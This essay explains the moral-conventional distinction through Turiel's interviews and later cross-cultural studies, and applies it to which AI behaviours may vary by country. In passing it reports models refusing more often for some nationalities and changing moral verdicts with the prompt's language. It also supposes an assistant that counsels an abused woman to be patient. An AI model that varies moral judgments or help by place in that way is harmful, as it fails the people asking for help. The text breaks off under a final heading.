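# The moral–conventional distinction and which AI behaviors may vary by place

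## Moral norms, conventions, laws and the ways an AI's behavior can vary by place

The moral–conventional distinction separates rules that people take to hold everywhere, such as the rule against hitting someone unprovoked, from rules that hold only where a group has adopted them, such as the rule that pupils do not wear pajamas to school. In the 1970s the psychologist Elliot Turiel and his collaborators began to show that even young children react differently when the two kinds of rule are broken. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* traces the long argument that followed about what those experiments prove. The distinction now also has a practical use, because companies offer a single AI system to users in many countries and someone has to decide which parts of its behavior should vary by country.

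Three examples show how an AI's behavior can vary by place. An assistant uses honorifics when writing in Japanese but not in English. The same assistant withholds an answer in one country because national law forbids the answer, but gives it elsewhere. A care robot with two distressed patients goes first to the older one in one country and to the younger one in another.

Hardly anyone would object to the honorifics. People disagree about the withheld answer, and much depends on what the law is and whether the assistant admits that it is leaving something out. The robot ought to make anyone uneasy. Yet the mechanism seems to be the same in all three cases: the system assumes its user belongs to a particular locale (a country, region or language community) and behaves differently there. The cases differ in the kind of norm involved. Japanese honorifics matter because Japanese speakers share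 a practice of using them, so that reason does not apply where the practice is absent. A statute is binding only within its jurisdiction. But if a patient has a claim to be helped first, that claim does not obviously depend on where she is.

### Kinds of norm

A norm is a rule of conduct that members of a group expect one another to follow. Cheng, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2026) start from nearly the same definition in *Cultural Compass*, a scheme for sorting norms so that researchers can test chatbots against them. They add that the word can also refer to what members of a group do on average. Average behavior can differ from what the group expects. For example, most people in a town may drop litter while expecting one another not to.

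That difference already matters for the care robot. In *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients*, Ng and Kasneci (2026) put choices of this kind to four language models and compared the results with data on whom people in each country would spare in a car crash. In all 117 countries ranked, people on balance favored the young, more strongly in some countries than in others. But an average of people's choices does not establish a rule that anyone expects a nurse to follow.

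People treat a moral norm, such as the rule against cruelty, as binding regardless of local custom or authority, and they usually justify it by appeal to harm, fairness or rights. A convention is a norm that depends on a shared local practice and could have been different. In examples from Cheng and colleagues, guests in Sudan should arrive within about ten minutes of the stated time, while guests in Chile may arrive a little late to a party but not to a business meeting. A legal requirement, such as the deadline for residents to file a tax return, binds because a recognized legal authority has made it, and applies within that authority's jurisdiction.

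In his textbook *Ethics* (1973), the American moral philosopher William Frankena places morality between law and convention. Like law, morality deals with matters of crucial importance to a society, whereas convention rests largely on "appearance, taste, and convenience". But no legislature can create or repeal a moral norm or a point of etiquette, and both morality and convention work mainly through praise and blame, without physical force. The claim about importance is the weaker part of this account, because some conventions matter a great deal.

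Driving on the left in France violates all three kinds of norm. It breaks a convention, because the French could have settled on the left, as the British did. It breaks the law, because French traffic law requires people to drive on the right. And it breaks a moral norm, because it puts other people's lives at risk. If France switched sides overnight, the convention and the law would change, but the moral norm against endangering people would stay the same, and driving on the right would now violate it. So a system can behave differently in different places while applying the same moral norm, as a navigation system does when it keeps drivers to the right in Calais and to the left in Dover.

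### Two senses of "moral"

The definition of a moral norm given above describes how people hold a rule and leaves open whether they are right to hold it. Frankena points out that the word "moral" can be confusing here because it has two meanings. It can mean morally right, as opposed to immoral, or belonging to morality, as opposed to nonmoral matters such as law, art or etiquette.

Whether a judgment is moral, as opposed to nonmoral, is a separate question from whether it is correct. A white American in 1950 who thought interracial marriage was wrong everywhere, whatever the law said, and not just bad manners, was making a moral judgment, but he was badly mistaken. In *O definiowaniu sądów, zasad i kodeksów moralnych*, an essay published in Polish, Frankena (1973) lists defining moral judgments and justifying them as separate problems.

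The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy criticizes some psychologists for presenting evidence that a judgment is moral rather than conventional and then writing as though they had shown it to be true. AI developers could easily make the same mistake. If a survey finds that people in some country regard a dietary rule as binding on everyone, it shows what kind of judgment those people make, but not that an AI assistant should rebuke foreigners for breaking the rule. Conversely, caning pupils may be wrong even if parents regard it as something for each school to decide.

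Developers also have no agreed test for what counts as moral. The philosopher R. M. Hare proposed that moral rules must be universalizable, by which he meant that they contain no names of particular people or places. Others proposed that moral rules override all other considerations, or that breaking them brings reproach from neighbors or guilt in the offender. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, decades of work on such proposals produced nothing close to consensus. Philosophers also disagreed about whether they were describing how people use the word "moral" or recommending how people should use it. The working definition used here is therefore that a moral norm binds people regardless of custom or authority. This definition picks out the features that Turiel turned into interview questions, and it clarifies what it means to ask whether a rule should apply in other places.

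### What can vary

The most visible parts of an AI's behavior to change by place are wording and format, such as the order of day and month in a date, the currency, and the register (the level of formality and deference). Register is hard to get right. Japanese verb forms mark respect, formality and social distance, but English ones do not, so systems translating from English have to supply something the original lacks. *JP-TL-Bench* (2026), a test of translation between the two languages, reports that the results are frequently too casual or wrongly honorific. Microsoft's *Breaking language barriers*, on adapting its Copilot assistant, reports that translation engines often mistake the honorific "san" for part of a person's name. In Korean, models frequently mix up two speech styles, *haeyo* and *hapsyo*, according to *LoCar* (2026), a test of in-car assistants. Both styles are polite, so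 a general check for politeness would miss the error.

The facts a system supplies can also vary, often unintentionally. *Measuring Moral LLM Responses in Multilingual Capacities* (2025) describes an experiment in which Fu and Liu asked parallel questions in several languages. Leading models of the time answered reliably in languages with plenty of training text but made more errors in languages with little, a difference that respect for local culture does not justify.

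A model may also help a user in one setting and refuse in another, and the evidence on how much refusals depend on nationality is mixed. *From Anger to Joy* (2025) had models adopt a nationality and attribute emotions to people in various events. Refusals were more common for Asia-Pacific personas than for others, with North Korea, Saudi Arabia and Afghanistan among the countries that contributed most. Meta's Llama 3.2 refused most often, and GPT-4o-mini never refused. By contrast, *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) tested politically sensitive content tied to different countries and found that a model that complied often for one country complied often for the rest. The two papers introduced the country in different ways and tested different models, all now old, so their results do not contradict each other. They do suggest that the choice of model can matter more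 than the country.

Actions are a newer category of AI behavior that can vary by place. Cheng and colleagues observe that norms about conduct in a restaurant do not currently apply to a chatbot, because it does not eat there, but that this may change as AI systems do more. An agent that books a table and pays the bill already has to decide whether to leave a tip, which American waiters rely on and Japanese waiters may find confusing.

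Finally, a model's moral verdicts can vary with the language of the prompt. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (Li, Kang and De Bie, 2026) describes a dilemma in which wealthy parents refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend, a recovering addict, unless she first takes a paternity test. One model condemned the parents when given the story in English but took their side when given a standard Chinese translation.

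### How the variation arises

Some of this variation comes from training data, because text in each language reflects the habits and opinions of the people who wrote it. Li and colleagues suggest this as one possible source of their result.

Their experiment also isolates the effect of the language in use. They gave nine models moral dilemmas in English and in Chinese and separately instructed the models to write out their reasoning in one language or the other, which makes four combinations. On 847 dilemmas from an English-language internet forum, changing the language of the written reasoning moved the share of verdicts against the narrator by 7.2 percentage points on average, while changing the language of the story moved it by 3.5. When both were in Chinese, models were mostly more lenient than when both were in English. Although the overall severity shifted, the models ranked considerations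 such as care, loyalty and equality in nearly the same order (an average correlation of 0.88, where 1 would mean the same order). Length may explain part of the leniency, since the Chinese reasoning was about a quarter as long as the English and shorter reasoning tended to go with lenient verdicts. The experiment also covers only one pair of languages.

Developers can further tune a finished model to localize it, which means deliberately changing its behavior for a particular place. eWeek's *OpenAI Looks to Localize ChatGPT for UAE Market*, which draws on reporting by the news site Semafor, describes a planned version for the United Arab Emirates that would combine the local Arabic dialect with content restrictions fitted to Emirati law and social values.

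Instead of changing the model, a company that deploys it can give it standing instructions, which the user usually does not see. This is cheap, but the results are mixed. Ng and Kasneci added a line telling each model which country it was in and that it mainly served local citizens. That line did not reliably make the models' choices match the differences between countries. Only prompts that also described local tendencies, with contrasting examples, produced consistent gains. *MET* (2026) describes a more elaborate method, in which the model first selects considerations suited to the situation and the culture, then reasons from them in the user's language.

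The last two routes lie outside the model. Software can infer a user's country from a network address, account details or phone settings. A separate filter can then check the finished answer and block it only in some countries, so two users see different things even though the model produced the same text for both.

Signals such as a user's network address and language are easy to confuse, but they track different norms. A network address is a fair guide to which country's law applies but a poor guide to manners. A Korean student in Toronto, for example, lives under Canadian law but still needs the right honorifics for a letter to her grandmother. Language is a better guide to manners than to law, since a language like Spanish is official in some twenty countries, each with its own statutes. An AI that relies on a single "locale" setting will therefore get either the law or the manners wrong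 for many people.

### Two errors

An AI can mistake conventions for morality. An assistant that scolds a Chilean guest for arriving fifteen minutes late to a party, because lateness supposedly shows contempt for the host, is treating another country's etiquette as a duty. This mistake needlessly imposes one country's manners on everyone. It can happen without ill will when a system's makers don't recognize that one of its defaults is local. A default is what the system does when nobody has told it where the user is or what the user wants. Cheng and colleagues found that three models broke fewer norms of countries such as the United States, Britain and Sweden than of China or South Korea, as one would expect from such defaults. However, another language model did the judging, and they call for checks by human experts.

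The opposite error is to treat morality as convention, which lets an AI's moral judgments vary without a principled reason. OpenAI's published rules guard against some of this. Its *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how its models should behave, bars localization in products such as ChatGPT from overriding anything above the level of a "guideline", except for legal compliance. *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026), also from OpenAI, adds that localization may change language or tone but not the substance or balance of facts. These rules cover law and fact, but they give less guidance on a verdict such as the one about the paternity test, which changed with the language even though the facts were the same. Li and colleagues leave open whether that counts as a failure, since bilingual people also judge differently in a second language. But a person who asks whether she has wronged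 someone has reason to want an answer that does not depend on the language she asks in.

Suppose a woman tells an assistant that her husband beats her. If she writes from Norway, the assistant urges her to get to safety, but if she writes from a country where many people excuse such beatings, it advises patience. Respect for the local culture cannot justify the second answer, because she belongs to that culture too, and she is the one asking for help. The reply should still vary by place in some details, namely the phone number of the nearest shelter, the law on protection orders, and how dangerous it would be for her to leave.

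## Turiel's test for telling moral rules from conventions

Before Turiel, the leading theories of moral development held that young children have only one idea of a rule. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget described it as the idea of something that adults impose and enforce. Lawrence Kohlberg, who extended Piaget's work in the United States, argued that when children between about two and a half and six call an act wrong, they mean little more than that people get punished for it. He thought they learn to tell justice from etiquette only later. If so, a four-year-old who objects to hitting is making the same kind of objection as one who objects to wearing pajamas to school.

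Turiel, a student of Kohlberg's, doubted this. He suspected that children think about morality and convention separately from early on, and that neither way of thinking grows out of the other. To show this, he had to find out which kind of judgment a child was making. He couldn't ask directly, because small children don't know the word "moral" and adults use it inconsistently. So he asked what would have to change for an act to stop being wrong, for example whether it would be all right if a teacher allowed it or if it happened in another country. A company faces the same question about other countries when it decides whether its AI system should behave differently abroad.

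### The interview

In *The Cognitive Science of Moral Judgment and the Tower of Babel Problem*, Stich (2024) divides the moral/conventional task into four steps. Interviewers usually also ask for a reason.

The interviewer starts with a vignette, a very short story in which someone breaks a rule. The story must be about something familiar to the participant, which for young children means the classroom or the playground. In one standard story, a boy pushes another child off a swing because he wants to use it. In another, a child comes to school in pajamas.

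Then the interviewer asks whether the act was OK. If the participant sees nothing wrong with it, the other questions have no point because there is no judgment to classify.

The authority question comes next. *Two Theories About the Cognitive Architecture Underlying Morality* (Kelly and Stich, 2008) gives a typical wording: what if the teacher said there was no rule about this at the school, and would it be right to do it then? The authority can also be a principal or a priest, depending on whom the participant would recognize as in charge.

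The interviewer asks whether the act would be OK in a distant town or a foreign country that the participant has heard of. The interviewer also asks whether it would be OK at other times, such as when the participant's grandparents were young or a hundred years from now. Finally, the interviewer asks why the act is wrong.

| Step | Question | Pushing a child off a swing | Wearing pajamas to school |
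|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongness | Was that OK? | No | No |
| Authority | Would it be OK if the teacher said there was no rule against it? | No | Yes |
| Other places | Would it be OK at a school in another country? | No | Yes, if they do that there |
| Other times | Would it have been OK when your grandparents were kids? | No | Yes, if they did that then |
| Reason | Why is it wrong? | "He got hurt" | "You're supposed to wear school clothes" |
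| Classification | | Moral | Conventional |

Turiel called the answers about wrongness, authority, place and time "criterion judgments", and the classification depends only on them. A judgment is moral if the participant thinks the act is wrong whatever the teacher says and in other places too, and conventional if the participant thinks it is wrong only in that place and only while the rule stands. The scheme has no name for other combinations, such as when a child thinks an act is wrong whatever the teacher says, but only at her own school.

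The reasons people give for their answers serve as a separate check. Turiel expected people who gave the moral answers to talk about harm, injustice or rights, and people who gave the conventional answers to talk about custom, good order, what the teacher wants or the risk of punishment. He could test this only because he did not use the reasons to classify the judgments. If he had counted a judgment as moral whenever someone mentioned harm, he would inevitably have found that moral judgments concern harm.

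The seriousness of an offense also does not determine whether it is moral or conventional. Turiel and his colleagues reported studies in which participants rated wearing pajamas to school, a breach of convention, as worse than stealing a pencil, a moral offense. Judith Smetana, another researcher in Turiel's group, also excludes judgments about punishment from the test, because people punish both kinds of offense. So a developer who asks people in ten countries how bad a behavior is will learn how strongly they object to it, but may not learn whether they think the objection applies abroad.

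The answers also depend on how the vignette describes the act. A French driver will say that driving on the left is not wrong in Britain, but that driving into oncoming traffic is. Turiel claimed that moral rules apply to everyone "in similar circumstances", so an interviewer has to decide which circumstances to hold fixed. This is not a problem with pushing a child off a swing, because a shove hurts in much the same way everywhere.

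### What the children answered

One of the first studies asked children about events they had just seen instead of invented stories. In *Social Interactions and the Development of Social Concepts in Preschool Children*, Nucci and Turiel (1978) observed ten preschools. Nucci and Turiel (1976) describe the method in detail in a preliminary conference report. The schools were around Santa Cruz, California, and the children were three to five years old. Two researchers made two ninety-minute visits to each school. When a child broke a rule, one researcher recorded the event and how people reacted, while the other interviewed a child who had seen it.

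Afterwards a judge who did not know the hypothesis sorted the events from their descriptions. An event was moral if it involved an injustice such as an injury, a loss or a broken promise. It was conventional if it upset the social order, as when a child made a mess, showed bad manners or jumped rope indoors. The researchers took a child to see an act as moral if she thought it wrong with or without a rule, and as conventional if she thought it wrong only because of a rule.

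In the preliminary data, the children and the judge agreed on 43 of 46 events, or 93%. In the published study, the children's view matched the researchers' classification in 83% of cases. That is still impressive for such young children, since moral and conventional events were about equally common in the first schools and guessing would have produced agreement about half the time. The result is narrower than later summaries might suggest. The interviews tested whether children thought the wrongness of an act depended on a rule, so the study provides little evidence about whether preschoolers think hitting is wrong in other countries.

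The judge's two categories were also rather crude. *Why is it Bad to Make a Mess* (Dahl and Kim, 2014), a study of 58 children aged three to five, treats messes as breaches of a separate "pragmatic" norm against causing inconvenience. A spilled drink is a nuisance whether or not any group has a custom about spilling, so it fits poorly under convention.

To learn where children get the distinction, Nucci and Turiel also looked at who reacted to each breach. Their preliminary figures cover 98 events at four schools, 50 conventional and 48 moral. Only adults responded to 46 of the 50 conventional breaches, mostly by telling the child what to do. Children responded to 82.5% of the moral breaches. The child who responded was nearly always the victim, who often cried or shouted and about a third of the time hit back or did something similar. In the full study, adults and children responded to moral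 breaches equally often, but adults still accounted for almost all reactions to conventional ones.

Teachers reacted about as intensely to conventional offenses as to moral ones. One told a boy who had drawn on something with a crayon that he would have to scrub it off after school, and called his behavior ridiculous. So children can hardly have learned the distinction from how angry the teacher got. Turiel proposed that a child who sees another child hurt, and who knows what pain is like, can work out without being told that people should not hurt each other. The observations show that preschoolers have the experiences this explanation requires, but not that they reason this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a child may prefer that the victim had not been hurt without concluding that people ought not to hit, and that Turiel does not say how the child gets from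 the preference to the rule.

Other early experiments used the fuller set of questions. Kelly and Stich report that participants in several of these, including the preschoolers in Smetana's 1981 study, judged moral offenses wrong regardless of authority and in other places too, but conventional offenses wrong only under the local rule. Researchers later found the same pattern in Chinese preschoolers, Korean children, Ijo children in Nigeria, and children and adults in the Virgin Islands. Changing the wording or order of the questions made no significant difference.

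The evidence still supports the point against Piaget and Kohlberg that young children do not treat all rules alike. Dahl and Srinivasan (2026), in *Moral Development*, write that three- and four-year-olds typically say hitting would be wrong where no rule forbids it, even if adults had given permission. It is harder to establish whether children are separating moral rules from all others, and religious rules show why.

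### Rules that bind only believers

Religious rules about dress, worship and food look like conventions, but a devout child may believe that God made them and that no human can change them. Nucci and Turiel (1993), in *God's Word, Religious Rules, and Their Relation to Christian and Jewish Children's Concepts of Morality*, asked 64 Amish-Mennonite children, aged 10 to 16, about four moral and seven nonmoral rules of their religion. They then repeated the basic design with 64 Conservative and 32 Orthodox Jewish children. The questions were whether religious authorities could change the rule, whether it applied to people outside the religion, and whether the act would still be wrong if God had said nothing about it.

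As Turiel would predict, the children thought that the authorities could not change the moral rules, that outsiders had to follow them too, and that the rules did not depend on God having spoken. Drawing on Nucci's later account of this research, Kunzman (2003) reports in *Religion, Ethics and the Implications for Moral Education* that over 90% of the children thought moral offenses were wrong even for people whose religion had no rule against them.

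The children thought that religious authorities could not change some of the nonmoral rules, as with a moral rule, but that these rules did not bind people outside the religion, as with a convention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes this combination to the Orthodox Jewish children in particular. For example, a child who answers this way about a dietary law thinks that her rabbi could not permit the forbidden food, but that her Christian neighbor does nothing wrong by eating it.

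Rules of this kind depend on the person rather than the country. An observant Jewish user in Oslo needs the same help with a menu as one in Jerusalem, and a secular user in either city may not want it. An AI assistant would do better to ask, or to go by what the user has already said.

Nucci went further and concluded from the religious interviews that even for devout children, morality rests on criteria independent of God's word. Kunzman thinks the evidence doesn't establish this. About 40% of the Mennonite children's justifications and 75% of the Jewish children's referred to harm or injustice, so many did not. Children who gave such reasons often cited God's law as well. Sam, an eleven-year-old Mennonite, insisted that stealing was wrong because God had forbidden it to everybody, then said it would still be wrong if God had never mentioned it. He evidently had another reason to object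 to stealing, but God's command may still have mattered to him.

Interviewers also asked what would follow if God had commanded stealing or murder. Kunzman objects that believers think of God as perfectly good, so the question requires them to imagine that their God does not exist. Faith, aged seventeen, seems to have seen the problem: "That changes the whole thing. So, I don't know." His objection is a good one, but it applies only to that question and does not undermine the children's more ordinary answer that people with no rule against stealing should not steal either. A smaller study, *The Role of Religion in the Domain Theory of Moral Development* (1997), found much the same among 51 Orthodox Jewish adolescents. Most of them applied typical moral rules to outsiders and did not think these rules depended on God's word.

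### Harm, justice and rights

The interview identifies moral judgments by their form, meaning whether authority or place makes a difference. Turiel also made a claim about their content, which in 1977 he limited to justice. By 1983 he had added rights and welfare, and he understood welfare largely as freedom from harm. His colleagues later added fairness and equality.

Turiel kept adding to his definition, and it is hard to tell from his writing what kind of definition he intended. He denied that he was reporting how English speakers use the word "moral". He had also written, with Shweder and a third colleague, that the meaning of "morality" is "something discovered, not stipulated". Stich, drawing on work with the philosopher Edouard Machery, offers the most helpful reading, which is that the interview picks out a class of judgments and the definition is a hypothesis about what those judgments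 have in common. On this reading, Turiel was entitled to revise the definition as results came in, and a result could also prove it wrong.

Turiel and two colleagues obtained such a result in 1991, when they asked American high school and college students about incest. Many students said that it was wrong, that it was wrong in other countries, and that no law or custom could make it right, which are the answers the test counts as moral. But they typically appealed to what is normal or natural, to religion or to tradition, rather than to harm, justice or rights. The researchers did not call these judgments moral because they thought it more precise to keep the word for typical cases of harm and unfairness. This protects the definition from contrary evidence. If a judgment must concern harm, justice or rights to count as moral, no interview could show that people moralize anything else. Shweder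 and the psychologist Jonathan Haidt have argued that in much of the world people do.

AI developers who use such interviews should therefore not assume that a rule protects anyone from harm just because people regard it as binding on everyone.

### Why these questions?

Turiel took his criteria from philosophers. His question about other places and times adapts Hare's idea that moral rules are universalizable, but applies it to a rule's scope rather than its wording. The authority question comes from Alan Gewirth, who held that people cannot escape a moral obligation by pointing to their own wishes or to an institution's practices. For convention, Turiel relied mostly on John Searle, a colleague at Berkeley, and made little use of David Lewis's theory that conventions are solutions to coordination problems.

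The philosophers never agreed on any of this, and Turiel did not try to settle their dispute. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he "simply picked a cluster of disputed philosophical proposals" and claimed that they identify moral judgments. The objection is serious. A Norwegian might think it wrong for Norwegians to neglect their elderly parents, but think that other societies may arrange these things differently. The interview would not classify her judgment as moral. Perhaps it isn't, but the interview can't be evidence of that, because it assumes that moral rules apply everywhere.

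The best reply is that science often proceeds this way, successfully. *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction* (Kelly, Stich and colleagues, 2007) sketched the idea, and the philosopher Victor Kumar (2015) developed it. It draws on Hilary Putnam's account of words such as "water" and "gold". Chemists could study water before they agreed on a definition of it. They began with samples that everyone called water, looked for properties that the samples shared and other liquids lacked, and discovered what water is. Water is a natural kind, a category that exists whether or not anyone has defined it well.

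Moral judgment might be a natural kind in psychology. Turiel began with clear examples of moral wrongs, such as hitting and stealing, and found that people treat them as wrong regardless of authority, place and time. They treat the wrongness of breaking a clear convention as dependent on all three. If these features regularly occur together, then Turiel discovered a mark of moral judgment, and it doesn't matter that he got the idea from a disputed philosophical theory.

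Kumar holds that people who make a moral judgment think of the wrong as serious, general, independent of authority and objective. "Objective" here means roughly that anyone who disagrees is mistaken. Unlike Turiel's version, Kumar's places no limit on what moral judgments are about, so the students' answers about incest don't count against it. However, the standard interview does not test whether people think of a wrong as objective, so Turiel's studies support only part of Kumar's list.

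The reply succeeds only if the features really cluster. Leaving time aside, the authority and place questions allow four combinations of answers. An act may be wrong everywhere and regardless of authority, which is the moral pattern, or wrong only under a local rule, which is the conventional one. It may be wrong regardless of authority but only for one group, like some of the Orthodox children's rules. Or it may be wrong everywhere unless someone in charge permits it, as a soldier might think about calling an officer by his first name. If moral judgment is the sort of natural kind Turiel's results suggest, nearly all answers should fall into the moral and conventional patterns. Kelly and Stich defend a rival theory, that people learn norms of every sort from those around them through a single mental system. Their theory predicts that almost any combination could turn up.

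The mixed answers about religious rules do not refute Kumar, since he allows that a natural kind can have exceptions. Biologists classify animals into species despite a few borderline cases. But the exceptions have to be uncommon, and the clustering has to help explain something. Kumar counts a category as a natural kind if it figures in general explanations, so classifying a judgment as moral should help predict something else about the person who makes it, such as whether she will punish an offender.

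The patterns must also hold for a wide range of acts, and the early research is weakest on this point. Researchers chose stories that children would understand, then kept using them with adults. One psychologist asked imprisoned murderers about playground offenses. If a study asks only about acts such as shoving and wearing pajamas, the answers may fall into two neat groups because the stories do. The reply needs evidence about the wrongs that adults commit and argue over. When Kelly and colleagues asked about acts such as whipping and slavery, the answers differed markedly from the moral pattern, although critics dispute both their methods and their analysis.

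## Harmful acts that people excuse by time, place or authority

Daniel Kelly, Stephen Stich and three colleagues suspected that Turiel's neat results depended on his playground stories. The philosophers Bernard Williams and Gilbert Harman had defended forms of relativism which suggest that people may condemn slavery or corporal punishment in their own society without condemning them in distant ones. In public arguments about Guantanamo Bay, a fair number of people seemed to think that official approval made harsh treatment of detainees acceptable.

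### Whipping, slavery and spanking

*Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction* reports a test of this in a short internet survey, which 1,635 adults completed without pay. Their average age was 28, and about five in six lived in the United States. Each participant read two versions of one story. After each version, they answered yes or no to whether the act was OK and rated how bad it was from 0 (not at all bad) to 9 (very bad).

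In one story, an officer on a cargo ship 300 years ago finds a sailor drunk on watch and gives him five lashes once he is sober. Participants learned that whipping was common and legal then, and that almost everyone thought it a proper way to discipline sailors. In the other version, an officer does the same on a large American cargo ship in 2004. Sackris reports in *Dissolving the Moral-Conventional Distinction* that roughly 10% accepted the whipping in the 2004 version and over 50% accepted it in the version set 300 years ago.

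The slavery stories produced a much smaller difference. Of those who read them, 11% said slavery was OK in ancient Greece and Rome, and 7% said so of the American South 200 years ago. The paper calls this difference dramatic, which is hard to accept because about nine in ten condemned slavery in either setting. Both versions were also set in the past, so comparing them is weak evidence of whether people excuse slavery because it happened long ago.

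Six other stories varied what the authorities allowed. In one story, a third-grade teacher spanks a disruptive boy who keeps hitting other children. In one version, the law and her principal forbid spanking, and in the other, there is no such law and the principal has told her she may. In another story, a sergeant threatens and physically abuses trainee commandos during mock interrogations, with or without his superiors' permission. The trainees often get bruises or injuries that last a week or more.

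| Act | OK if the authorities forbid it | OK if they do not | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusing commando trainees | 9% | 58% | 49 |
| Spanking a pupil | 5% | 44% | 39 |
| Hitting | 14% | 52% | 38 |
| Whipping a sailor | 6% | 22% | 16 |
| Abusing prisoners | 1% | 15% | 14 |
| Pulling hair | 4% | 14% | 10 |

Each participant judged both versions of a story, so at least the share in the last column must have changed their answer when the rule changed. That share is large for spanking and commando training. But in four of the six stories, most participants still condemned the act when nobody forbade it. The result for hitting doesn't fit well with the suspicion that prompted the study. Turiel's group asked children about this sort of act, yet about half of these adults accepted it when no rule forbade it. So the switch from playground offenses to adult ones can't fully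 explain why the results differ from Turiel's.

### The same questions in seven societies

Fessler, Barrett and colleagues (2015), in *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies*, extended similar questions well beyond American internet users by interviewing 237 adults. Five of the societies are small-scale: the Tsimane' and the Shuar in South America, villagers on Yasawa in Fiji, the Karo Batak in Indonesia and the Sursurunga in Melanesia. The other participants came from a village in western Ukraine and two cities in California.

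The acts were plainly harmful or unjust: a man steals a stranger's money, beats his wife without provocation, injures a friend who had accidentally hurt him, cheats a stranger at market, spreads a false rumor that his rival is a thief, bribes a witness to blame the innocent party for a fight, or rapes a woman he does not know. Participants rated each act on a five-point scale from extremely bad to extremely good. They then rated it again, supposing first that a local authority had called it "not bad", then that it had happened long ago, and finally that it had happened in a distant society. About 95% of the first ratings were "bad" or "extremely bad", and the analysis covers only those cases.

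In all seven societies, people on the whole judged the acts less bad when they happened long ago or far away. An authority's approval lowered condemnation in four societies, and the other three showed a similar trend that was not statistically significant. Ukrainian villagers softened their judgments a great deal, Californians less, and Yasawans only a little. The groups also differed in which acts they excused. Cheating at market was among the acts that the Shuar and the Ukrainians were least willing to excuse on these grounds, but among those that the Yasawans, Tsimane' and Californians excused most readily.

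Two critics, Jared Piazza and Paulo Sousa, pointed out that only a minority of participants went from calling an act wrong to calling it not wrong, and that only a minority softened their ratings at all. In *Moral parochialism misunderstood*, Fessler, Holbrook and colleagues (2016) do not dispute these counts, but answer that most of the people who changed their ratings softened them. More than four times as many softened their judgment as hardened it when an authority approved of the act, more than nine times as many when it was long past, and more than eleven times as many when it was far away. They also reduced the scale to two categories, as the critics wanted, and still found the effect in six of the seven societies.

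The scale inflates these ratios because it has only two grades of badness. Anyone who began at "extremely bad" could only stay there or soften, so even careless answers would produce more softening than hardening.

The two sides are also defending partly different claims. Fessler and colleagues argue for moral parochialism, the hypothesis that people evolved to react most strongly to nearby wrongs because condemning a remote offender does little for one's reputation or safety. A modest softening found in many societies would support this hypothesis even if most individuals never showed it. They compare it to finding that a quarter of people around the world fear rubber snakes but not frayed electrical cords. Turiel's test, however, depends only on whether people still judge the act wrong, and someone who moves from "extremely bad" to "bad" still does. Most of the answers from the seven societies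 therefore still fit the moral pattern. The softening is a bigger problem for Kumar, who counts seriousness among the marks of a moral judgment.

### Did the stories change too much?

Turiel's claim was about similar circumstances, but some of these stories change the circumstances along with the date or the rule. An officer 300 years ago might be weeks from any court, with few other ways to enforce a watch that everyone's life depended on. Someone who thinks harsh discipline is justified only when nothing milder would work can consistently excuse him and condemn the officer of 2004.

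The spanking story has a similar flaw. When the authorities forbid spanking, the teacher also breaks the law and disobeys her principal. A participant who considers spanking a reasonable punishment will object only to the disobedience. Her answer doesn't show that an authority can suspend a rule against harm, because she has no rule against this harm. In the commando story, official permission may even affect what the trainees have agreed to undergo. The objection is strong against these stories but much weaker against the later study, since it is hard to see how distance could justify rape.

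Sousa, Allard and colleagues (2021), in *Folk Moral Objectivism*, turn the objection into a hypothesis that people judge a harmful act objectively and universally wrong when they see it as unjust. They challenged an experiment by Sarkissian and colleagues in which two judges disagree about whether a man was wrong to test a new knife by stabbing a random passerby. American participants were fairly willing to say that at least one judge must be mistaken when both judges were American, less willing when one came from an isolated Amazonian culture, and less still when one was an alien. Sousa's group suspected that participants imagined the alien had taken the stabbing for a ritual or a punishment. Follow-up questions to 615 people supported this suspicion, and once the researchers had fixed the design, participants mostly said that only one side could be right. This is good evidence that people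 fill in missing details when a case is exotic, but all the participants lived in the United States, so we don't know what Ukrainian or Fijian villagers would say.

Participants may also have misunderstood the question, and when asked whether an act would be bad in another society, reported what people there think. Fessler and colleagues admit that they can't rule this out. They reply that people tend to idealize the past, so reports of past opinion should not have been milder, and that the softening varied from act to act in a way that reporting alone would not explain. Neither point settles the matter, and an experiment by Margoni and Surian, which Sackris describes, strengthens the worry. Participants who gave their personal judgment readily condemned acts at other times and places, but those explicitly asked to evaluate the act in its foreign context treated it more like a breach of convention.

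### Excusing the person

A person can do something wrong and not be much to blame for it. The officer of 300 years ago grew up among people who saw nothing wrong with whipping, and participants may have said that it was "OK for Mr. Williams" because they didn't want to blame him for sharing the views of his time. If so, they excused him without saying whether the whipping was wrong.

Neither study can rule out that participants merged their judgments of the act's wrongness and the person's blame, because neither asked about the two separately. Fessler and colleagues did ask how each act would affect the offender's reputation as a good or bad person, and the answers closely tracked the ratings of how bad the act was. They took this to show that participants were making moral assessments, but it is also what one would expect if participants were merging the two judgments.

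*Moral parochialism and causal appraisal of transgressive harm* (2022), which compared Seoul with Los Angeles, provides some indirect evidence against this reply. The Koreans were more inclined to explain wrongdoing by the offender's situation, and the Americans by the offender's character. If people soften their judgments because they blame circumstances, the softening should have been greater in Seoul, but it was about the same in both cities. Still, explaining an act by its situation is different from excusing someone who didn't know better, so the reply remains plausible until someone asks about the two separately.

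### How many exceptions can a natural kind have?

Kumar's more general defense is that the features of a natural kind usually occur together but need not always do so. This is fair, but Stich (2019), in *The Quest for the Boundaries of Morality*, doubts that Kumar can say what "usually" means. For example, it is unclear what it would mean to claim that moral offenses are usually more serious than conventional ones, since nobody has a record of most actual offenses and there is no obvious way to compare all the possible ones.

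The same difficulty affects generality and authority. Six stories about authority, chosen because they seemed likely to be problem cases, can't show how common such cases are among moral judgments in general, and neither can forty years of research using stories about swings. Stich adds that no study had tested all four of Kumar's features on the same participants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the success of the natural-kind defense "very much an open question", which seems right.

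### Sackris's case for dropping the distinction

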